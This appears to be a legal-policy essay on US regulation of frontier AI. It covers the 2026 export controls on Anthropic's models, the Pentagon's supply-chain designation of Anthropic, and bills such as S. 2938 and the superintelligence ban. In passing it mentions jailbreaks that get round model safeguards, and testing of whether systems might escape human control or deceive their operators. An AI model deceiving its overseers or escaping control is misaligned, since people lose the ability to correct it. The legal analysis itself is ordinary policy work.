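The Washington Legal Foundation, which is taking part in litigation against FINRA, thinks better supervision would not be enough. Morgan (2026), writing for the foundation in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too.

Morgan's main argument concerns the Appointments Clause rather than delegation. The President must normally appoint people who exercise significant federal power, with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint less senior officers. FINRA's officials write rules, examine brokers and enforce federal law, but none of them are appointed in any of these ways.

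The Washington Legal Foundation made this argument in a friend-of-the-court brief supporting William Kielczewski, who wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn an SEC order upholding penalties that FINRA imposed on him. The foundation objects that FINRA enforces federal law while claiming to be a private company that the Constitution does not bind (Washington Legal Foundation, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, 2026). The court had not scheduled oral argument when the foundation filed the brief on July 22 (Andrews and Morgan, *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur*, 2026), and no decision had appeared by early December.

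Supporters of an AI body reply that a government agency would approve its rules and could review or reverse its decisions. This is a good answer to a private delegation claim, and appeals courts have accepted it for the securities industry for decades. Duncan points out, however, that the older cases did not decide whether FINRA can exercise executive power. The reply is a weaker answer to Morgan, because if FINRA's hearing officers need a federal appointment, the SEC's agreement with their decisions does not give them one.

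Duncan gives a better reply in rejecting a Texas racetrack's claim that the Racing Authority's directors needed federal appointments. He rejected it because the Authority is not part of the government. Under a Supreme Court test from an earlier Amtrak case, a company counts as part of the government if Congress created it by a special law to serve government goals and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Authority was a Delaware nonprofit before the act passed, and it chooses its own directors. The D.C. Circuit does not have to follow Duncan, but FINRA, also a Delaware nonprofit, can make much the same argument.

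People regulated by a private body may lack due process protection, because the Fifth Amendment limits the government. The Sixth Circuit left open whether the amendment applies to the Racing Authority's investigations and enforcement. If a private AI body failed Tern's model without giving reasons, the body might argue that it owed Tern no due process. Congress could prevent this by writing procedural protections into the statute. If the agency made the final decision and Tern had a protected interest, Tern could also bring a due process claim against the agency.

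Congress could instead make the body public and let the head of the supervising department appoint its board. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in 2010 for the accounting oversight board, whose members the SEC appoints. This change would answer the foundation's main objection if the people who made the decisions were also properly appointed.

Such a body would lose much of the independence that Thomas values. He argues that independent agencies no longer offer protection from politics because the President can now remove their leaders at will. He therefore wants only the private board to have the power to remove its own members. But judges have treated the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors as a point in favor of that system. The Cato Institute adds that Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control over securities self-regulators in 1975, after gaps had appeared in their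 work. An AI body might start with more freedom than FINRA has now, but that freedom would make it easier to challenge in court.

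## Federal action against AI models in 2026 without an approval statute

The Trump administration was influencing which AI models reached the public while companies and officials were still debating a new regulator. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep two models away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from all customers. Two weeks later OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request. Congress had given no agency the power to approve AI models, so the administration had to rely on older statutes or the companies' cooperation.

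### From a voluntary review to an order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and began offering it for defensive security work. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on such models on May 21 but did not, out of concern that it would hurt American competitiveness. He signed a similar order on June 2. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to submit certain leading models to a group of federal agencies for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

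Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But nothing in the final order's section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting Mythos or another model, Fable, or transferring either to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic found the order too complex to enforce any other way.

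The government and Anthropic explained the order differently. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that Lutnick warned in his letter of exploitation by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Anthropic said the government was worried about "jailbreaks", ways of getting around a model's safeguards. It said those at issue were minor and also found in other companies' models. Both accounts could be true, since a foreign spy could use a jailbreak. But if Anthropic was right about the other models, the government still had to explain why it restricted only Anthropic's.

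On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and told the government who was taking part. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that the government had requested the limited launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

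The export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them on June 30 after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. In his second letter to Anthropic, Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" even for foreign nationals inside the United States (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

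### Was this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now has the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, since officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The government had just restricted Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it, so the public cannot tell what developers are being asked to do.

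The Cato Institute, which usually disagrees with the Center about regulation, reached much the same conclusion. It objects that developers have no public standard to meet, no written reasons to answer and no appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions lifted, and Cato says the government justified them with verbal evidence instead of an expert report.

The government denied that it was licensing models. After Trump signed the June order, the White House said on social media that it was not conducting AI model oversight (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). The government described the Anthropic letter as an export control aimed at foreign intelligence services and said that OpenAI chose to cooperate.

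The critics are probably right about the pressure on OpenAI, but the two episodes were legally quite different. Anthropic received something close to a stop order, limited to foreign nationals, and could have faced penalties for ignoring it. No known order prohibited OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. If OpenAI had sued, the government could have argued that the company agreed to wait, so nobody had deprived it of anything. OpenAI would have needed evidence of a threat, and the Anthropic letter alone might not have been enough.

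Informal pressure is therefore harder to challenge than an approval statute. Suppose an official calls Tern Labs and suggests delaying a release by two weeks, without giving a reason or mentioning a penalty. Tern may feel it has no choice, but it would have no written decision to show a judge. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

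### What export-control law allows

The administration did not publicly identify the legal basis for the June letter when Lutnick sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for a particular activity. Commerce has often sent these "is-informed" letters to chip companies about specific customers that might be involved in weapons programs, but it had never used one to cover every foreign national in the world.

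Commerce had a good claim to control part of Anthropic's business. The act covers software and technology as well as physical goods. It also lets the government restrict Americans' activities relating to specific foreign military intelligence services, which fits the reason Lutnick gave. In January 2025 the Biden administration had used the act to control exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

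The claim is weaker for people who only use a model through Anthropic's servers. The act defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. A Canadian nurse in Ohio who asks Fable to translate a letter receives a translation, not the model's weights or source code. Commerce had generally taken the view that giving customers remote access to software does not export the software. It could reply that some answers contain controlled technology, such as instructions for building a weapon, and that jailbreaks make such answers more likely. That would be a better argument for blocking those answers than for blocking harmless uses such as translation.

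No plausible reading of the act requires a license to sell access to an American citizen in the United States. The June letter had that effect only because Anthropic could not practically separate foreign users from the rest. A developer that had already checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

Export law is also poorly suited to open models. Current regulations generally exempt software that its developer has published for anyone to download. Tern might therefore need a license to send its weights to one company in France but not to post them online, where anyone in France could download them. Commerce could change the regulations, but it is strange for a safety regime to exempt releases that nobody can reverse.

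Congress also created a process for controlling emerging technologies, with interagency review and public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global (2026)). He may be right about a single letter, but if Commerce routinely used such letters to control new models, a developer could argue that the department was avoiding the process Congress created.

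### Why Congress can delegate more in foreign affairs

Tern would probably lose a nondelegation challenge to the export statute. Congress told the government to restrict exports when they would significantly strengthen another country's military at the expense of American security, or when restrictions are necessary to significantly advance foreign policy. It also required the government to fully consider the effect on the American economy. A court could find an intelligible principle in those instructions even without giving foreign affairs special treatment.

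The main precedent for special treatment is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Prosecutors charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had delegated too much power. The Supreme Court upheld the law, although it had struck down the hot oil and poultry provisions the year before.

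Justice Sutherland, who also wrote the opinion against the coal companies' labor code that year, gave several reasons. The President has constitutional powers of his own in foreign affairs, so Congress is partly adding to authority he already has. He can learn about conditions abroad from diplomats and confidential sources. Those conditions can change quickly, and negotiations may need secrecy, so Congress would find it hard to write detailed instructions in advance.

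Sutherland made broader claims about presidential power that later courts have treated with caution. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to read his opinion as giving the President unbounded power over foreign affairs. His practical reasons still make sense for a sale of Tern's weights to a Russian agency, but they have little to do with whether Tern may sell a tutoring service in Ohio, even if a foreign government would also like to use the model.

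The government would face a harder challenge under the major questions doctrine if it turned export control into a general approval regime. Suppose Commerce wrote to every frontier developer and refused to license any model until its own experts were satisfied, knowing that the companies could not screen out foreign users. It would be using an export law to control a domestic industry, a stretch much like the one the Supreme Court rejected in *West Virginia v. EPA*. A court would probably want much clearer authorization from Congress than the words "export" and "transfer".

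A license requirement for sending weights to China is different, because controlling such transfers is the ordinary purpose of the act. The June letter falls between these cases. It legally restricted only foreign nationals, but many of them lived in the United States.

The justices also disagree about whether the doctrine applies to national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in the 2025 phone case that the Court had never applied it in that field. But three of the justices who ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources* rejected a foreign-affairs exception, at least for tariffs.

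### How much courts can review

A developer with a good argument about the export statute might still struggle to get a judge to rule on it. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections that let courts set aside arbitrary decisions. If Commerce ignored Tern's evidence that a jailbreak did not work, Tern could not bring the kind of claim that a vaping company can bring when the FDA ignores its marketing plan.

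A company can still bring two kinds of claim, that the agency violated the Constitution or that it acted entirely outside its statutory power (*ultra vires*). *Ultra vires* claims are difficult to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese yarn maker accused of using forced labor. The company argued that Congress had not authorized such restrictions for human-rights reasons, but the court required a more extreme error than an ordinary mistake about the law. The Supreme Court compared *ultra vires* claims to a "Hail Mary pass" in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

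Anthropic's argument about remote access might have won in an ordinary case but still failed under this test. The definition of "export" is fairly clear, but Commerce could offer a plausible reason for stretching it. Courts would also be reluctant to lift a restriction immediately if officials said foreign spies were using the model.

Limited review does not necessarily make the delegation unconstitutional. *United States v. Bozarov* (9th Cir. 1992) was a prosecution under an earlier export statute with a similar exemption. The trial judge dismissed the charges because Congress had delegated power without ordinary judicial review. The Ninth Circuit reversed, partly because the government has broader powers in foreign affairs and because courts could still hear constitutional and *ultra vires* claims.

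This makes due process especially useful to a company facing an export order. The company may be unable to argue that Commerce weighed the evidence badly, but it can still argue that Commerce should have disclosed the evidence and considered the company's reply.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the other existing statute that officials have considered using to control AI developers. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and require companies to put defense contracts ahead of other work. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to impose the reporting duty in his 2023 order.

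In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic provide its Claude models without restrictions on military use. Whether or not that would have been lawful, the threat illustrates the act's purpose, which is to help the government obtain things it needs. An official who wants to stop Tern's release needs a different power, one to keep a product away from everybody else.

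The power to allocate services comes closest. Congress let the President use it as he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and an inventive lawyer could argue that this includes deciding who may use a model. But Congress barred him from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and critical, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

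A frontier model does not easily fit that description. Serving one takes scarce chips, but when Tern gives a bank access to its model, the military can still use the same model. The government might argue that the limit does not apply because a model is a service, not a "material". That reading would give the President more power over a chatbot than over steel, and a court applying the major questions doctrine would be unlikely to accept it without clear evidence that Congress intended that result.

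Congress must also renew most of the act periodically. Its provisions are most useful to an AI regulator that wants information from developers or priority access to computing power.

### Secret evidence and Ralls v. CFIUS

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small companies that were planning wind farms in Oregon. One of the sites was inside restricted Navy airspace. The purchase came before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal officials who review foreign purchases of American businesses. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies and remove what it had installed. Ralls had met with the committee and answered its questions, but nobody had shown it the evidence or explained the danger.

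Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision to stop a foreign purchase. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), Judge Henderson wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the bar did not prevent a court from deciding whether the procedure was fair. The government argued that Ralls had taken a risk by completing the purchase without first asking for approval. The court answered that Ralls owned the companies under state law, and that the possibility of a later presidential order did not eliminate its property interest.

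The court held that before taking Ralls's property, the government had to give the company notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence, and an opportunity to rebut that evidence. Ralls had no right to see classified material, and the judges did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. Ralls and the government settled the following year.

*Ralls* would be very useful to an American developer that the government ordered to withdraw a model. Suppose officials had three documents about Tern's model: an intercepted foreign message, a university's report on a jailbreak and a log of the government's own tests. Officials could withhold the message if it was classified. If the report and log were not, Tern should be able to see them and respond, for instance by explaining that it had fixed the jailbreak two days before the tests.

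The government would have a reasonable answer if the order restricted only exports. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court wrote that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Commerce could argue that a company therefore has no protected interest in exporting, and so has less claim to a hearing than Ralls, which already owned its wind farms. This argument is stronger for a foreign customer in Paris than for one in Ohio, because Anthropic was already doing business in Ohio under American contracts.

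*Ralls* is also less helpful to a developer seeking its first approval. A court might still require the government to disclose the unclassified test results, but Tern would first have to show, as *Roth* requires, that the statute gave it more than a hope of approval.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Two courts have considered how much process the government owed Anthropic, though the dispute was about military procurement. Since 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using versions of Claude made for national security work. It wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

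On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March he issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims about the statute, retaliation and due process (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On September 25, a divided panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on all three issues (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

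The statutory rulings differ largely because the statutes do. The California case involved Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin thought this meant covert attacks, not an open disagreement about a contract. She also found that Hegseth had given only boilerplate assurances that no less intrusive measure was available, and that the wrong official had prepared the risk assessment. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

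Section 4713, the statute at issue in the D.C. Circuit case, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. He did not require a hostile motive, because he thought the statute concerned what a supplier does to the product, not why (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026)). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority would resolve ambiguities in the government's favor because of national security concerns.

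Judge Henderson, who had written *Ralls*, dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Her objection is strong because nearly every software company chooses what its products will and won't do.

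The judges disagreed about retaliation, although they considered much the same events. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, citing the officials' public attacks on its "arrogance" and ideology. Katsas concluded that the department had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term. These rulings depend on the First Amendment, so they do not establish how much notice or what kind of hearing a developer should get.

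### What the two courts decided about due process

Lin first had to find that Anthropic had a protected interest. She relied on a "stigma-plus" test, under which the government deprives someone of liberty if it damages their reputation and also takes away a legal right. Officials had publicly labeled Anthropic a danger to national security and taken away its right to compete for government work. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic also had a property interest.

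Lin then found that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting, because the main reason for the designation was a mistake. A four-page Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. She thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if asked.

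The government could not show that the matter was too urgent for it to hear from Anthropic first. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic to say "we are very close here" on a contract. The government also worried that future versions of Claude might contain hidden flaws, but Lin saw no need to act before hearing from the company, because the Pentagon controls when it deploys a new version. The same reasoning would apply to an approval regime, because the model stays unreleased while the agency reads the developer's reply.

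The D.C. Circuit viewed the Pentagon's actions more favorably. Section 4713 normally requires notice and an opportunity to respond before a designation, but an agency head can delay these steps if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth determined that one did. Katsas held that the department satisfied due process because it promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest them. By June 4, about three months after the designation, Anthropic had received a decision on reconsideration, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

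The majority also found that the department had failed to follow the statute's advance procedures but that the failure was harmless (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)). It reasoned that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That may be true, but this reasoning benefits an official who has already made up his mind. Lin rejected a similar argument in her case because Hegseth might have reconsidered with more complete information.

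The harmless-error ruling is also in tension with a decision the same appeals court made five weeks earlier. Hesai, a Chinese maker of sensors for cars, challenged its place on a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies". According to Lin, the D.C. Circuit required notice, disclosure of the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before such a designation, unless the government showed a particular need for urgency. The court refused to presume that a reply would have made no difference. The Pentagon can point out that the two designations rest on different statutes and that Hegseth made a finding of urgency about Anthropic. Even so, it is odd that Hesai was entitled to reply before being designated when Anthropic, an American company, was not.

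Neither ruling decided whether the government can require approval before a developer releases a model. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and Lin emphasized that it could choose any supplier. Section 4713 lets an agency control its own supply chain, not what a hospital or a bank buys. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, partly because it saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A ban on public release would do much more harm to the developer and its customers, so the government would need a better reason for acting without a hearing.

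Still, government lawyers would probably cite the September decision to defend an AI stop order. They could argue that prompt notice and a later chance to respond satisfy due process when an official finds an urgent danger. Tern could answer that it was losing its entire market rather than one customer.

The September decision may not last. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court, arguing in part that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's due process precedents (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed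 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision had appeared by early December. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts under Section 4713, while Lin's injunction blocks the designation under the other statute and the wider ban.

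## Bills that require government review before release

A statute could give developers a published standard, written reasons and a way to appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June 2026. Several bills before Congress would make developers submit frontier models to the government before release, though none had become law by early December. In some, it is unclear what happens if the government receives a model and never responds.

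### Testing without approval

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems. Testers would estimate how likely a system is to escape human control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or become a weapon for a foreign adversary, then give the developer a formal report.

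The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to participate in the program and give the Secretary of Energy whatever the Secretary needed for it, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system, meaning give outsiders access to it, "unless that person is in compliance" with those two duties. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

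Legisletter's *S. 2938* calls this a "mandatory federal review system", while MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a research institute that worries about superintelligence, describes it as a duty to disclose information before deployment. MIRI's description is closer because, although review would be mandatory, the bill sets no test that a model must pass and gives the Secretary no power to refuse it. If the testers concluded that Tern Labs' model would help terrorists build a weapon, they would put that in their report, and Tern could still release the model the next day.

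The results would mainly help Congress decide what to do next. The Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A nondelegation challenge would be weak, because the Secretary could not decide which models the public may use. Congress also kept control of the computing threshold. The Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That check is tighter than the one Justice Kavanaugh suggested when he raised the idea of making independent agencies submit proposed rules to Congress. The drawback is that the threshold would stay at 10²⁶ until Congress approved a change, however quickly the technology advanced.

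The bill's weak point is that it does not define "participate". Suppose Tern hands over its weights on March 1 and the department has not started testing by June. Tern has probably participated, since the department only has to "offer" testing and no provision requires Tern to wait for the report. But a Secretary who wanted to delay the release could claim that Tern has not participated until the tests are finished, or could keep asking for more data. Either tactic would turn the program into an approval regime with no standard or deadline for approval.

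A court would probably reject this, because under the major questions doctrine it would want much clearer statutory language before letting the department block frontier releases. But Tern might have to release its model to get a ruling, and it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it lost. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that Minnesota could not enforce railroad rates with penalties so heavy that the companies dared not test the rates in court. Tern could make a similar argument. It could also ask a judge to rule before the release, though its model would lose value while it waited.

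The bill does not provide for a hearing or an appeal. This matters little as long as the department cannot refuse a model, but would matter a great deal if the Secretary's tactics worked. The bill also does not specify whether the fine is civil or criminal. Tern would have a better vagueness argument about "participate" if the fine were criminal, because courts demand more clarity from criminal laws.

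The bill also appears to contain a mistake about timing. The ban on deployment has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the program might not exist for another 90 days. Companies could not participate before then, so the bill, read literally, would stop them all from selling access to covered systems, including systems already in use, until the department was ready. A judge would probably avoid this result by holding that the duty to participate starts when the program does, but Congress could also fix the problem with one sentence.

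The bill does not require developers to volunteer information before training or internal use, an omission MIRI regrets. But developers must provide materials on request, and the definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The Secretary could therefore ask Tern for information while it was still training a model.

S. 2938 has not advanced since its introduction, but its ideas may survive in a broader AI law. U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn circulated a draft of that law in March 2026, and its sections on the duty to participate and the evaluation program have the same titles as those in S. 2938.

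### Senator Warner's two bills

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two review bills. He introduced the first, S. 5061, on July 21, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents*. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), as that bill is officially named, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model 21 days before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act followed in September as a separate bill, not a revision of the first. It would create a safety board and require access 45 days before release.

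Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the September bill would give the board too much authority. The strength of this objection as a constitutional argument depends on what the board could do after the 45 days. If it could only study the model and give advice, it would have little power over anyone, and the nondelegation doctrine would hardly apply. If Tern had to wait for the board's consent, the bill would create an approval regime, and Congress would have to supply a standard for granting consent. Cruz's objection is also political, because an advisory board can still embarrass a company that ignores its advice, though that does not usually violate anyone's rights.

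The wait itself would raise few due process problems because it would apply to every developer of a covered model. How much it delays a release depends on when the 45 days start. Tern's model, for example, would lead its rivals from March 1 to July 1. If Tern can give the government access while it finishes its own safety tests, the wait may not delay the release at all. If it has to finish everything first, the release slips to April 15, and Tern loses 45 of its 122 days in the lead.

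The July bill would also create a board, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The board could not approve or refuse a model, but it would recommend security practices and develop a process for deciding which capabilities are dangerous. Its members would include outside experts, some of them employed by AI developers, and people chosen by the heads of five agencies and departments, among them the NSA and the Treasury.

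The NSA could not do so either. Tern would have to hand over its weights and the software needed to run them, then wait 21 days. If the NSA had not even opened the files by then, Tern could release the model. Inaction by the NSA would therefore favor the developer, at least before considering the bill's penalty clause.

That clause applies to a developer that released a model without giving the NSA timely access. The fine is at least $100,000 for each day a frontier model is available without the developer "having obtained the voluntary security guidance" that the NSA is supposed to share. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* summarizes the fine as lasting while the model remains available, which leaves out the guidance condition. A developer that keeps its model available can end the fine only by getting the guidance from the NSA, which has no deadline for producing it.

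The bill contains two useful protections. Before starting an enforcement action, the Attorney General must give the developer notice and seven days to comply. But to comply, the developer must withdraw the model from the market as well as give the NSA access, so a company that missed the deadline by one day would have to cut off its customers. NIST must also set up a procedure for developers to contest whether they need to register a model in a new public registry. That procedure would be well suited to settling whether the law covers the model at all, but the bill does not connect it to the 21-day rule. Tern could therefore owe a fine for failing to give the NSA access while it was still contesting whether it had to register.

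### A model that "could be modified"

The July bill covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. President Biden's 2023 order used similar wording but required that the modification be easy. Without that requirement, the bill's definition appears to cover nearly every general-purpose model.

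Suppose a university publishes a small model that translates medical records. With enough money and data, a team of chemists could retrain it to design poisons. They would have replaced most of the university's work by the end, but the original model "could be modified" to do this, so on a literal reading the university should have given the NSA 21 days' access. The university's researchers could not have learned this by testing the model, and would have had to guess how much work a stranger might put into changing it.

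The university would have a stronger vagueness challenge than Tern. A company whose product clearly falls within a law usually cannot complain that the law is unclear to others, and Tern's model already performs well at dangerous tasks. The university could fairly say that the definition gave it no warning and let officials choose whom to pursue. But a court would be more likely to narrow the definition than to strike it down, perhaps by covering only modifications that are realistic and fairly cheap. A court would also tolerate more vagueness because the penalties are fines.

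The board's evaluations would help more if the definition referred to them. The bill uses almost the same words as the definition when it tells the board to develop a way of deciding which capabilities count as dangerous. But it does not protect a developer whose model scored below the board's danger level. The university could pass every evaluation and still face the claim that somebody could have modified its model.

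Congress should keep some version of the phrase, because if Tern publishes its weights, other people can train the model to ignore its safeguards. A better definition would specify how much effort the modification may take. It might cover a model if someone could make it perform a listed dangerous task using publicly known methods and no more than 1 percent of the computation used to train it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 10²⁴. Tern or an agency could test whether a model is covered by trying to modify it within that limit.

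### Computing power or capability?

The threshold in S. 2938 is much clearer, but some cases are still uncertain. Suppose Tern uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by practicing tasks. The bill probably covers the model, because both stages are training and together they use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose Tern downloads another company's model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and adds only 10²³ of its own. The bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, but it does not define "substantially". Tern might also use distillation, training a small model with 10²⁵ operations on answers from a much larger one. The small model could inherit many of the larger one's skills while staying under the threshold, unless the government also counted the computing power behind the larger model.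 The bill adds to the uncertainty by defining "computing power" to include the resources used to deploy and run a model as well as those used to train it.

These are accounting problems, and a page of definitions could solve most of them. With a capability definition, people would still disagree about how to measure danger, which accounting rules can't settle. Tern might not learn whether such a definition covers its model until months after it starts training. A fixed threshold also doesn't leave officials to decide who is covered, so it is easier to defend against both vagueness and nondelegation challenges.

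A threshold does not measure danger. A small model trained on virus data might be more dangerous than a large one trained to forecast the weather. This flaw matters less in S. 2938 than it would in an approval law, because a developer whose model crosses the threshold only has to take part in testing.

Congress could use the computing threshold to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which models need approval. Tern would know before training that it had to run the tests, and the agency could not hold up a model just for being large. The small virus model would still fall below the computing threshold, so Congress might add a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data.

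### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and an approval regime that would follow the pause.

The sponsors have described their definition of superintelligence in two ways. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say current models already meet that description. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover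 a system capable of disempowering humanity.

A flat ban largely avoids the nondelegation problem because Congress itself, rather than an official, weighs the benefits of superintelligence against the risks. But someone still has to determine whether a particular model is superintelligent, and under this bill a jury might do so, since a violation can carry up to 20 years in prison. The ban therefore makes the vagueness problem worse, because it adds a severe criminal penalty when it is very hard to tell which models are covered.

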